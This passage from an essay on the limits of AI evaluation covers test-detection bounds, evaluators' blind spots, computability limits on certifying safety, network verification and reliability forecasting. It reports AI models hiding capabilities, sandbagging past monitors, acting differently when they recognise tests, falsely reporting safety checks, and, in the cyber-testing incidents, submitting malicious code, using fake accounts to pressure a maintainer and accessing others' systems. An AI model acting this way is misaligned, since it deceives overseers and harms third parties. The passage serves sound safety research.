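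Rewording the announcement therefore broke the switch, and an evaluator would have noticed that the model was behaving oddly but would almost never have seen it comply. Santos-Grueiro also takes the ease of the training as evidence that a preference for simple solutions doesn't rule out such models. That is true when the training data explicitly include the switch, as they did here. The experiment doesn't show how often a switch arises when nobody puts one in the data.

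### How far behaviour in use can differ from behaviour in tests

A model can change its behaviour only as far as it can tell the two situations apart. Suppose that tests and real use are equally common, and that the best possible guess from the input alone about which is which is right with probability $p$. Let the model's failure rate be $f_T$ in tests and $f_U$ in use. An observer could guess "use" whenever the model fails and "test" whenever it passes, and would be right with probability

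$$\tfrac12 f_U + \tfrac12(1-f_T) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(f_U - f_T).$$

The model's reply depends only on its input and chance, so this guess can't be more accurate than the best one. Therefore $f_U - f_T$ is at most $2p-1$.

In the lava simulation, the best guess is "test" if there are guardrails and "use" if there are none, which is right 75% of the time. The failure rates in testing and in use can therefore differ by at most 50 percentage points, and they differed by 48.4. Santos-Grueiro derives a similar limit, $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the signal and the situation, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. Here it gives a looser limit of 66 points.

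If the best guess is right only 55% of the time, the failure rate in use can be at most 10 percentage points higher than the rate in tests. That would be reassuring about common failures but not about rare catastrophes. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a million, the best guess would have to be right no more than 50.00005% of the time.

The evaluator also has to know $p$. Training a program to tell tests from use shows only that $p$ is at least as high as that program's accuracy, and a better program might be more accurate. Showing that the model itself can't recognise tests would be enough, but that requires showing that a capability is absent. A model that says it can't tell the difference may be mistaken or, if it has something to hide, lying.

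### Distinctions that the evaluator cannot draw

Even when a model's behaviour reveals something, the evaluator has to be able to detect it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes evaluators and models by the inputs they can tell apart. Each has a *partition*, which groups together the inputs it cannot distinguish. Differences between inputs in the same group cannot affect a model's replies or an evaluator's verdicts.

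Mahran's worked example has twenty inputs. Each is a solution to a problem, with reasoning that is either valid or flawed and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer. In what Mahran calls the echo test, a model receives a solution and must return one that looks the same to the judge.

| What the model reads | How it replies | What the judge finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning and answer | Always claims valid reasoning, with the right answer | Passes all twenty |
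| Answer only | Always claims valid reasoning, with the right answer | Passes all twenty |
| Answer only, but takes 8 for 3 | Same reply to 3 and 8 | Fails on at least one of them |
| Reasoning and answer, but takes 8 for 3 | Same reply to 3 and 8 when the reasoning is alike | Fails on at least one of them |

The models in the top two rows give identical replies, so the judge can't discover that one of them reads the reasoning. Mahran proves that this holds generally. If a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that the evaluator can, it can reply in a way that makes it look exactly like a model that sees no more than the evaluator does. A model that confuses two inputs can't hide this if the evaluator tries both and no reply is acceptable for both. Passing therefore sets a lower limit on what the model can tell apart, but no upper limit.

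Suppose the evaluator adds a second judge who reads the reasoning. The model in the top row could then show its ability by reporting flawed reasoning as flawed. If it keeps claiming that all the reasoning is valid, it fails on every flawed solution, but so does the model that can't read the reasoning. The evaluator can now prove that a model has the ability, but still can't tell whether a model that fails is hiding it. Treating failure as a sign of concealment would be worse, because with the original judge the evaluator would accuse both models that confuse 8 with 3 and clear the one that was hiding something.

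These theorems concern which replies are possible, but a real model might be unable to work out the replies it needs. They also assume that the model stays the same. Fine-tuning creates a different model, which is why Greenblatt and colleagues could recover abilities that their models had hidden. The half of the theory that detects weak models has little bearing on language models, because anything that can copy its input counts as telling all inputs apart, even if it understands none of them. Mahran accepts that telling inputs apart is necessary for competence but not sufficient.

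The theory is more useful when it is the model that can't tell two situations apart. A model that can't tell a test from a real situation has to treat them alike, so an evaluator gains more from making tests harder to recognise than from making them harder to pass.

Mahran also shows how a second source of information limits concealment. Suppose an agent reports that it ran all the safety checks, and the evaluator compares the report with a log that the agent can't influence. The agent can lie undetected only if the log would be the same whether or not the report was true. If the log records that some program ran but not which one, the agent can run a different program and claim that it was the safety check. A written explanation from the same agent adds no protection, because the agent controls both the report and the explanation.

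### What recent incidents show about recognising tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, that is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute's analysis, AISI (2026), reports that no real-world harm resulted.

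When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about why the newer models attacked less. Better training may have made these models less inclined to attack in any setting, or they may hold back when they recognise a test and attack as readily as before when they don't.

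The replays do not show whether training or awareness of being tested explains why the newer model attacks less often. Suppose that Mythos 5 attacks in 20% of runs and the newer model in 4% (invented figures). If training explains the whole difference, the newer model will also attack about 4% of the time in similar situations in use. If awareness explains the whole difference, it may attack 20% of the time. Another thousand runs of the same scenario would measure the 4% more precisely but would not help decide between the two explanations.

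Researchers can't isolate the effect of recognising a test just by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. A model can recognise a test without saying so, and the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. For example, a run in which the model reaches a real website may look less like a test and also give the model more to attack.

A better experiment would change how recognisable the test is and keep the task the same. The evaluator would prepare a standard version and a more realistic one, assign runs to them at random, and measure recognition and attacks in each. Suppose the newer model recognises the standard version 60% of the time and attacks in 4% of runs, but recognises the realistic version 20% of the time and attacks in 12%. Recognising the test would then explain at least part of its good behaviour. Assuming that the extra realism affects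 attacks only through recognition, and that the effect is linear, the model would attack in about 16% of runs if it never recognised the test. If attacks instead stayed at 4% while recognition fell, better training would be the more likely explanation.

The evaluator would need about 180 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 4% and 12%, so 43 runs would be too few. And if the newer model recognised both versions equally often, the experiment would not answer the question.

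AISI tried one change to the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This didn't lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The model may have believed the target was real and attacked anyway, or it may have taken the statement as part of the exercise. A statement in the prompt is weak evidence that a situation is real, since an evaluator can write the same statement in a simulation.

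Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of these cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

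A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no one to get hurt, and might not attack if it thought the situation was real. An evaluator who ignores whether the model recognises the test may therefore overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it. This affects only conclusions about propensity, because a model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, even if it thought the system was simulated.

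An earlier experiment measured how much knowing about a monitor helps models evade it. As Mahran recounts, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted models to underperform on purpose while another model read their reasoning and answers. This monitor approved between 2% and 6% of their successful attempts when they didn't know about it. When they knew about it and had instructions to hide from it, it approved between 16% and 36%, so it still caught most of them.

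### Different minds with the same behaviour

The models discussed so far that an evaluator couldn't tell apart still behaved differently in some situations, even if only in ones the evaluator couldn't observe. Philosophers of psychology have considered a harder case, in which two minds work differently but respond in the same way to everything.

Some theories describe the mind as a set of modules that pass information to one another, such as one that analyses sounds and another that looks up words. Researchers try to work out how the modules are arranged from what people can and can't do, especially after brain damage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that no method is sure to find the true arrangement, even with unlimited evidence of this sort, because some different arrangements produce the same responses and the same patterns of lost abilities.

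A simple example is a task that depends either on one module or on two in sequence. In both arrangements, damage to any module destroys the ability. If the modules do nothing else, researchers who see only which abilities patients have kept can't tell the arrangements apart, however many patients they study.

In the same year, Jeffrey Bub replied that the problem is solvable under certain restrictive assumptions about how modules connect. Under those assumptions, a complete set of behavioural observations determines the structure of a normal mind. Bub's method represents the modules as a network and never chooses a network if another candidate allows only some of the same paths between modules. The learners who saw only approved outputs similarly preferred narrow guesses.

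Bub replies by excluding the troublesome arrangements, which doesn't contradict Glymour's argument. Behavioural evidence can't show whether excluding them was right, because an excluded arrangement may produce exactly the same behaviour as a permitted one. The justification has to come from elsewhere, such as anatomy.

An AI model's aims and beliefs raise a similar problem, because different combinations of them can produce the same answer. Suppose a model says that a program has no bugs. It may believe this and aim to tell the truth, or it may have noticed a bug and aim to please someone who hasn't. Further answers won't show which aim it has, however many there are, if the true answer about each program is also the pleasing one.

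### Learning to answer as the evaluator would

People train models partly by rewarding answers that an evaluator judges to be correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues ask in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) whether this can produce a model that reports what it believes, including about *latent* facts, which the evaluator can't observe directly. They define an answer as truthful if it is true, and as honest if it is the one the model considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. They prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, so rewarding true answers is a sensible way to encourage honesty if the evaluator can recognise which answers are true.

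They then consider an evaluator who makes *learnable* mistakes, meaning that on some training questions, given the information available to the model, the answer the evaluator is most likely to mark as correct differs from the one most likely to be true. Suppose an engineer checks whether a model correctly labels programs as sound or faulty, but overlooks a certain kind of bug 90% of the time. When the model detects such a bug, answering "sound" earns the reward with probability 0.9 and "faulty" with probability 0.1. A model that maximises reward will answer "sound" even though it has detected the bug.

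Friedl and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every model that earns the maximum reward is an *evaluation simulator*, a model that gives the answers it expects the evaluator to believe. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels a random 10% of programs, the model still does best by answering "faulty" for every faulty program.

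The theorem applies only to models that earn the maximum reward, and real training may not produce such models. If the overlooked kind of bug appears in 1% of the training programs, an honest model misses only 0.8% of the reward. Training might not correct such a small loss, but it would still favour dishonesty over honesty.

More tests by the same engineer would also favour the wrong model. On programs with the overlooked bug, the simulator would score about 90% and the honest model about 10%. The two models behave differently, and the engineer can see both answers but prefers the wrong one. Similarly, Mahran's judge can't certify a distinction that the judge can't draw.

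A second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator believes" then earn the same reward on every training question, and they come apart only on questions too hard for the evaluator. If the training method has no preference among models that earn the maximum reward, it may produce either an honest model or a simulator. The theorem doesn't say how likely each one is. That depends on which solutions training favours, and it isn't obvious whether predicting the evaluator is simpler than reporting the truth. (Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, which avoids the question of what honesty means for a model that has quite different concepts.)

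An evaluator can partly overcome this problem by planting bugs in sound programs, because the evaluator then knows the right answer without having to find the bug. Suppose the model can't tell planted bugs from natural ones, a share $s$ of the bugs of the overlooked kind are planted, and the evaluator always marks answers about planted bugs correctly. Answering "faulty" then earns the reward with probability $s + 0.1(1-s)$, and answering "sound" earns it with probability $0.9(1-s)$. Honesty earns the reward more often once $s$ exceeds $4/9$, or about 44%. But if the model can recognise planted bugs, it can report only those. It is also hard for the evaluator to think of planting a kind of bug that the evaluator overlooks.

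### Whether a hidden difference matters

A natural objection is that safety depends on what a model does. If two models always do the same thing, they cause the same harm, so nobody needs to know which has the better aims. Some philosophers would even deny that the aims differ. Friedl and colleagues note that dispositional theories define belief by how it corresponds to behaviour. On a strict version, two systems that behave the same way in all possible circumstances have the same beliefs.

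The objection is right about models that behave the same way everywhere and never change, but it doesn't apply to most of the cases that worry safety researchers. The agent that relied on guardrails went into the lava and died as soon as they were missing, and an evaluation simulator gives wrong answers about the bugs that people most need help to find. In both cases, the difference shows up in use but not in the test scores. Evaluators ask about a model's aims because an answer would help them predict behaviour they haven't seen.

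Two models that give the same output for every possible input can still respond differently to further training, which matters because developers go on training their models. Suppose the strength of some harmful behaviour in a model is the product $uv$ of two of its weights. In one model, both weights are 0. In another, $u = 0$ and $v = 2$. The product is 0 in both, so neither ever shows the behaviour, and if the models are otherwise identical, they give the same output for every input.

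Suppose that a developer accidentally includes a training example that rewards the behaviour at strength 1. Standard training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error $\tfrac12(1-uv)^2$. In the first model, a small change to either weight alone leaves the product at 0, so neither weight moves, and repeating the example has no effect. In the second model, a small change to $u$ changes the product. One step of size 0.1 raises $u$ from 0 to 0.2 and the strength of the behaviour from 0 to 0.4.

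The example shows that a model's present behaviour, even all of it, doesn't determine how it will behave after an update. An evaluator who could train a copy of each model would find the difference after one training step, and one who could read the weights could find it without running either model. Real models have billions of weights, so two of them would be very unlikely to behave identically.

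## Inspecting the program instead of its answers

An evaluator who has a model's code and weights can do more than run tests. A billion tests will probably miss all 201 of the $2^{40}$ inputs on which the one-line program fails, but anyone who reads the line can see where it fails. Reading can also prove that a program is safe. If a program contains no instruction that opens a network connection, it won't open one, whatever its input.

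But some short and clear programs are no easier to judge from their code than from their answers. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproved in November 2026, is that no such number exists. The program got past two million without finding one, but an evaluator can't show that it is safe without proving the conjecture.

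### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

No single algorithm can read any program and work out whether it is safe, for a reason that goes back to the halting problem. Suppose that a program $D$ could always determine whether a given program, run on a given input, eventually halts or runs for ever. We could then write a program $G$ that reads a program's text and uses $D$ to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. $G$ runs for ever if $D$ outputs "halts", and halts if $D$ outputs "runs for ever". When we run $G$ on its own text, either output from $D$ would be wrong, so $D$ can't exist.

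The same limit applies to safety. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, illustrates this with a two-step program. The first step runs another program $M$, and the second performs an unsafe action. If $M$ does nothing unsafe itself, the combined program is unsafe exactly when $M$ halts. An algorithm that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem.

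In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof starts with a program that runs for ever without giving any output. We can assume that it lacks the property, because otherwise we could use the opposite property instead. Some other program, $q$, has the property. For any $M$, we can build a program that first runs $M$, discarding any output, and then, if $M$ halts, does what $q$ would do with the input. This program has the property exactly when $M$ halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given program has the property would solve the halting problem.

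Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a network instruction, and those are often easy to check.

Using a more intelligent system to inspect programs doesn't remove the limit. Kang and Kim consider a system in which a trained model proposes exploits and a checker tries each one. An exploit that passes the check is real. But if the system stops after a number of attempts that a program can calculate in advance, it misses infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is. If it missed only finitely many, somebody could add those to the system as a list of exceptions, and the corrected system would decide a question that no program can decide.

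### Questions that stay open even in the limit

The halting problem is undecidable, but a procedure that may change its answer can still settle it in the limit. Putnam proved that such procedures can settle a question exactly when "yes" and "no" can each be written as "there is some $a$ such that, for every $b$, a check succeeds", where a program can carry out the check. (*On the arithmetical complexity of models* credits this result to Shoenfield.) This condition is the computable counterpart of Kelly's, which requires each answer to be a countable union of refutable claims.

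"This program halts on every input" doesn't meet the condition, because the answer "yes" can't be put in the right form. The answer "no" can, since it means that there is some input on which the program is still running no matter how many steps it has taken.

No computable method settles the question. To see why, suppose a method reads a program's text and keeps outputting "yes" or "no" forever on whether the program halts on every input. A program can reproduce its own text, so we can write a program $p$ that, on input $n$, runs the method on $p$'s text and halts once the method has output "no" $n$ times. If the method outputs "no" twelve times and then settles on "yes", $p$ runs forever on input 13, so the right answer was "no". If the method outputs "no" infinitely often, $p$ halts on every input, so the right answer is "yes", but the method never settles on it.

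This is the same argument that showed that no method can settle, from the results so far, whether failures stop. The evaluator now has the complete text of $p$, which fixes the answer, but still can't compute that answer even in the limit.

The rule that a system must always shut down eventually after receiving a stop command has this form. If the rule instead requires shutdown within a fixed number of steps, one late shutdown proves that the system breaks it, so whether the system follows the rule is decidable in the limit. A deadline therefore makes the rule easier to check and more useful.

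### Which verdicts can have a certificate

Pérez-Acle applies these ideas to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides which of them may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and take unlimited time, but must support every verdict with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. If a program performs a forbidden action, the certificate could be the number of the step at which it does so. The table shows what is possible for three rules if one method has to work for every program.

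| Rule | Can certificates prove every violation? | Can they prove every case of compliance? | Can a computable method settle it in the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No | No |

Certificates can't prove every leak of a secret. Suppose a program publishes a 0 when the secret is 0. When the secret is 1, it runs another program $M$ and publishes a 0 only if $M$ halts. Its output depends on the secret exactly when $M$ never halts, and no system of certificates can prove this for every $M$ that never halts.

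Pérez-Acle also identifies the properties of visible behaviour that certificates can prove for every program that has them. They are the properties that a finite record of behaviour can establish, whatever the program does later, provided that some program can list all the records that establish them. "Calls the audit program on input 0" qualifies, but "never deletes a file" doesn't, because a program could still delete a file after any finite record ends.

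Part of the proof starts with two programs, one that has the property and another that does everything the first does and more, but lacks the property. A third program behaves like the first while running $M$ in the background, and switches to the second's behaviour if $M$ halts. The third program has the property exactly when $M$ never halts, so certificates can't prove the property for every program that has it.

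Rice's theorem shows only that no algorithm can give the right answer, yes or no, for every program. Pérez-Acle's result shows which of the two answers can have certificates. The older Rice–Shapiro theorem showed this for the functions that programs compute, and Pérez-Acle extends it to actions that a program takes while it runs. An evaluator could establish any property that has such certificates just by running the program and watching it. So if a method has to work on every program, reading the code doesn't let it prove any more behavioural properties than running the program does.

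Any set of rules that certifies only programs that never perform the forbidden action will miss some safe program, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Because the rules never certify an unsafe program, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and is safe. In four examples, it was about 940 characters longer than the certifier. Anyone who trusts the rules can follow this argument and add the program to the approved list, but the extended rules will then miss another safe program.

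### Programs that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) examines whether a property survives when a system modifies itself, with self-modification represented by an update rule that turns each program into its successor. The theorem assumes that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour, that a program that never answers lacks the property both before and after the update, and that at least one program has the property and loses it in the update. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program and its successor either both have the property or both lack it.

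Under these assumptions, whether a program agrees with its successor is a property of the program's behaviour. Some programs have this property and others don't, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita describes the result as Rice's theorem one level up.

The paper then concludes that even if an evaluator knows that a system is safe now, no algorithm can determine whether it will be safe after its next update, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that the property is answering every request, and that the update replaces every program with one that never answers. All the assumptions hold, but an evaluator who knows that a program answers every request can conclude that its successor won't. In this case, no algorithm can determine whether a program had the property to begin with.

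The conclusion does hold for some other updates. Consider a program that, on request $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps and answers "done" if $M$ has halted by then and "not yet" otherwise. This program answers every request. Suppose the update makes programs run forever wherever they would have answered "done". The updated program answers every request only if $M$ never halts, so no algorithm can predict the effect of this update on every program that now answers all requests.

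Gumbau Mezquita also considers the reply that real computers are finite. Exhaustive search can settle whether a system is safe on a machine of one fixed size, but no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it is safe on machines of every finite size. Gumbau Mezquita derives this from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, a result in logic about statements that are true in all finite structures. For example, a system might run $M$ for as many steps as the machine's size allows and do harm if $M$ halts. An evaluator can check this system on a machine of any one size, but a general method for checking all sizes would solve the halting problem. This extends the limit to collections of finite machines, but a developer who releases one model with a fixed maximum prompt length has to settle only the single-machine case, which exhaustive search can do.

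### One program is easier than all programs

The main objection to using these theorems to argue against AI safety is that a developer doesn't need a method that works for every program. CSER points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and that engineers have proved that a whole operating system was implemented correctly. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

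A certifier can also reject every program it can't prove safe, as the eBPF verifier does when it checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's core. The verifier rejects some safe programs, but their programmers can rewrite them. Pérez-Acle proves that a certifier can always reach a verdict if some decidable set of programs includes every program it must admit and none that are forbidden.

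Difficult programs may also be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs that could be classified as safe or unsafe, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. Trained models aren't random programs, but the result fits CSER's view that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle usually takes deliberate effort.

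The objection is even stronger for a neural network. A typical language model produces each token by a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so the halting problem doesn't arise. If its prompts and replies have a maximum length, a finite calculation can settle any precisely stated question about them. The halting problem can arise again if an agent writes and runs its own programs. CSER replies that designers can build AI systems that don't run arbitrary programs, but coding agents are useful largely because they do run new programs. Developers of these agents can instead limit how long each program runs.

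A time limit makes questions about safety decidable, but deciding them can still take a lot of computation. Pérez-Acle considers a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the time limit, the program has time to make the prediction false. A checker that is right about every program must therefore sometimes run for roughly as long as the limit. For programs with $m$ bits of memory, the corresponding limit is $2^m$ steps, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 bits.

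### How far neural network verification has got

That bound comes from programs that can run a checker on themselves, which an ordinary network can't do. But verifying a network can take a lot of computation for another reason. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether any input in a given range makes such a network produce an output in a given range. A method that could do this quickly for every such network would give a fast way to solve every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

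A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Consider a logical puzzle made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", where the task is to make every clause true at once. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-x_1-x_2-(1-x_3)\bigr)$$

is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The network adds up one such expression for each clause. To discourage inputs between 0 and 1, it then subtracts $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each variable, which is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly find out whether this ever happens could therefore quickly tell which puzzles have solutions.

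Despite the hard cases, verifiers can handle many networks by calculating bounds for whole ranges of inputs at once. Suppose a verifier must prove that $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ never exceeds 0.6 when $x$ is between 0 and 1. The ReLU term is between 0 and 1, so a crude upper bound on the expression is 1, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier can then split the range at one half. The expression equals $x$ below that point and $1-x$ above it, so it is at most 0.5 in both halves, which completes the proof. A network with $k$ ReLU units can have up to $2^k$ combinations of zero and active units, so verifiers rely on good bounds to eliminate many combinations at once.

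*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the networks on which researchers compare such tools. They range from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 138 million. The largest is an image classifier, and the tools try to determine whether small changes to its input values, from just one of them to all 150,528, can change its answer. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any tool could verify it.

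The competition also included two small transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. A tool had 100 seconds to determine whether changing every colour value in a small image by at most 1/255 of the full range could change the classification. The team that proposed this test had reduced the number of layers because transformers are hard to verify. Even with unaltered images, the two networks classified only about 60% correctly. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large as these networks.

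A verifier also needs a mathematical definition of failure. "The classification changes" is easy to define, but nobody has a formula for "helps someone build a weapon". An evaluator could use a second network to judge the outputs and verify both networks together. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which one network draws a car at a requested distance and a second estimates the distance from the picture. Proving that the estimate matches the request doesn't prove that the picture is right, because the second network could misjudge the distance.

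Verifiers can also contain errors. The competition gave 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, and one of its benchmarks tested the verifiers themselves. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that a proof deserves only as much trust as its checker, and quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

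### What internal activity adds

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its weights and internal activity. Two models that give the same answers may arrive at them differently, so this research can help with questions that observing behaviour doesn't settle, though its results are usually evidence rather than proof.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This suggests that deeper access helps, but because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell how much the weights contributed. In the sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues, a team that could examine internal activity couldn't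 reliably identify which models were sandbagging until it was allowed to train them.

Even an imperfect tool can provide evidence that further testing can't. In the earlier example, tests could never raise the probability that a model was safe above 98%, because some unsafe models pass every test. Suppose an interpretability tool flags 90% of those unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If it doesn't flag this model, the probability that the model is safe rises to about 99.8%. If it does, the probability falls to about 84%. The model is still probably safe, but the evaluator has good reason to investigate.

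These calculations depend on the tool's error rates, which Srivastava's theorem about probes assumed were known. To measure them, researchers need models whose hidden properties they already know. They also have to check that the tool detects the right thing. A lie detector developed on models told to lie may respond to the instruction rather than the lie, and so miss a model that lies without being told to.

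An evaluator would need to see a tool catch all of about 30 unsafe models to conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of similar models. Marks and colleagues' audit included only one model with a hidden aim, and Taylor and colleagues' included only two that deliberately underperformed.

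## Assumptions, monitoring in use and models that change

A model may answer a few thousand prompts during an evaluation and billions after its release. A developer can draw conclusions about its behavior after release only by assuming some link between those prompts and the tested ones. This would be easy if every faulty model failed on half of all inputs, as a faulty parity program does, but that assumption is implausible for a language model, and more realistic ones are weaker and harder to check.

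### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, extrapolates from the failure rates of the prompts most likely to cause a failure. It calls a prompt's failure rate its elicitation probability. An evaluator can often calculate this without waiting for a failure, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a particular harmful text gives the probability that the model will produce it.

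The method forecasts how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves when prompts become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 reaches $10^{-2}$ and one in 100,000 reaches $10^{-1}$. A developer who expects 100,000 similar prompts should expect one that elicits the behavior about once in ten tries, although nothing in the sample came close to that.

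If $p_n$ is the probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, the method assumes that

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, which Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest probabilities in the sample. They justify the formula with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that the largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions.

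They tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample was too low 72% of the time.

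The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across all the prompts, which can be high even if no single prompt reliably produces one.

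Their forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. They didn't study users who adapt their prompts after each refusal, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the samples. The method would also miss a failure that gives no gradual warning. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model comply but doesn't affect its responses to other prompts. A sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase. The straight line may then fit the ten highest probabilities perfectly, because all ten come from ordinary prompts.

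### Taking the worst prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have some grounds for confidence before testing starts, such as a simple back-up system that can stop a driverless car. Bayesian statistics can combine these grounds with test results, but it needs a prior, which spreads probability over every possible failure rate. An assessor might be able to defend "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000" but have no idea how to spread the 80% over the rates up to that limit, or the other 20% over the higher rates.

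*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor considers every prior that fits the stated belief and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

Suppose this assessor wants to show that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. For a record without failures, the worst prior puts the 80% at exactly one in 10,000, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the 20% just above one in 1,000, where the rate is unacceptable but a clean record is as likely as possible. A run of 1,000 passes has a probability of 90.5% at the lower rate and 36.8% at the higher one, so the assessor's confidence is at least

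$$\frac{0.8\times 0.905}{0.8\times 0.905+0.2\times 0.368}\approx 0.91.$$

If the assessor can defend a prior belief of 80%, confidence reaches 95% after 1,731 passes. The $3/n$ rule requires about 3,000, and it doesn't assign a probability to this particular model being safe. If the assessor can defend a prior belief of only 50%, it takes 3,270 passes. The saving therefore comes from the prior belief, and the assessor needs evidence for that belief from outside these tests.

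A convenient prior can bring in assumptions that nobody meant to make. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 4,602 passes, this assessor can claim a 99% chance that the next 46 runs will succeed. A more cautious assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates (below one in a million, from there to one in 10,000, and above that) and assumes the worst within each range. This assessor needs 46,861 passes to make the same claim.

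Too little prior belief can make the method useless. Suppose an assessor states only that the software has a 90% chance of being free of faults, and nothing about how often faulty software fails. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% at a failure rate close to 100%. One failure rules out fault-free software, and no number of later passes helps, because this prior then leaves no lower failure rate possible.

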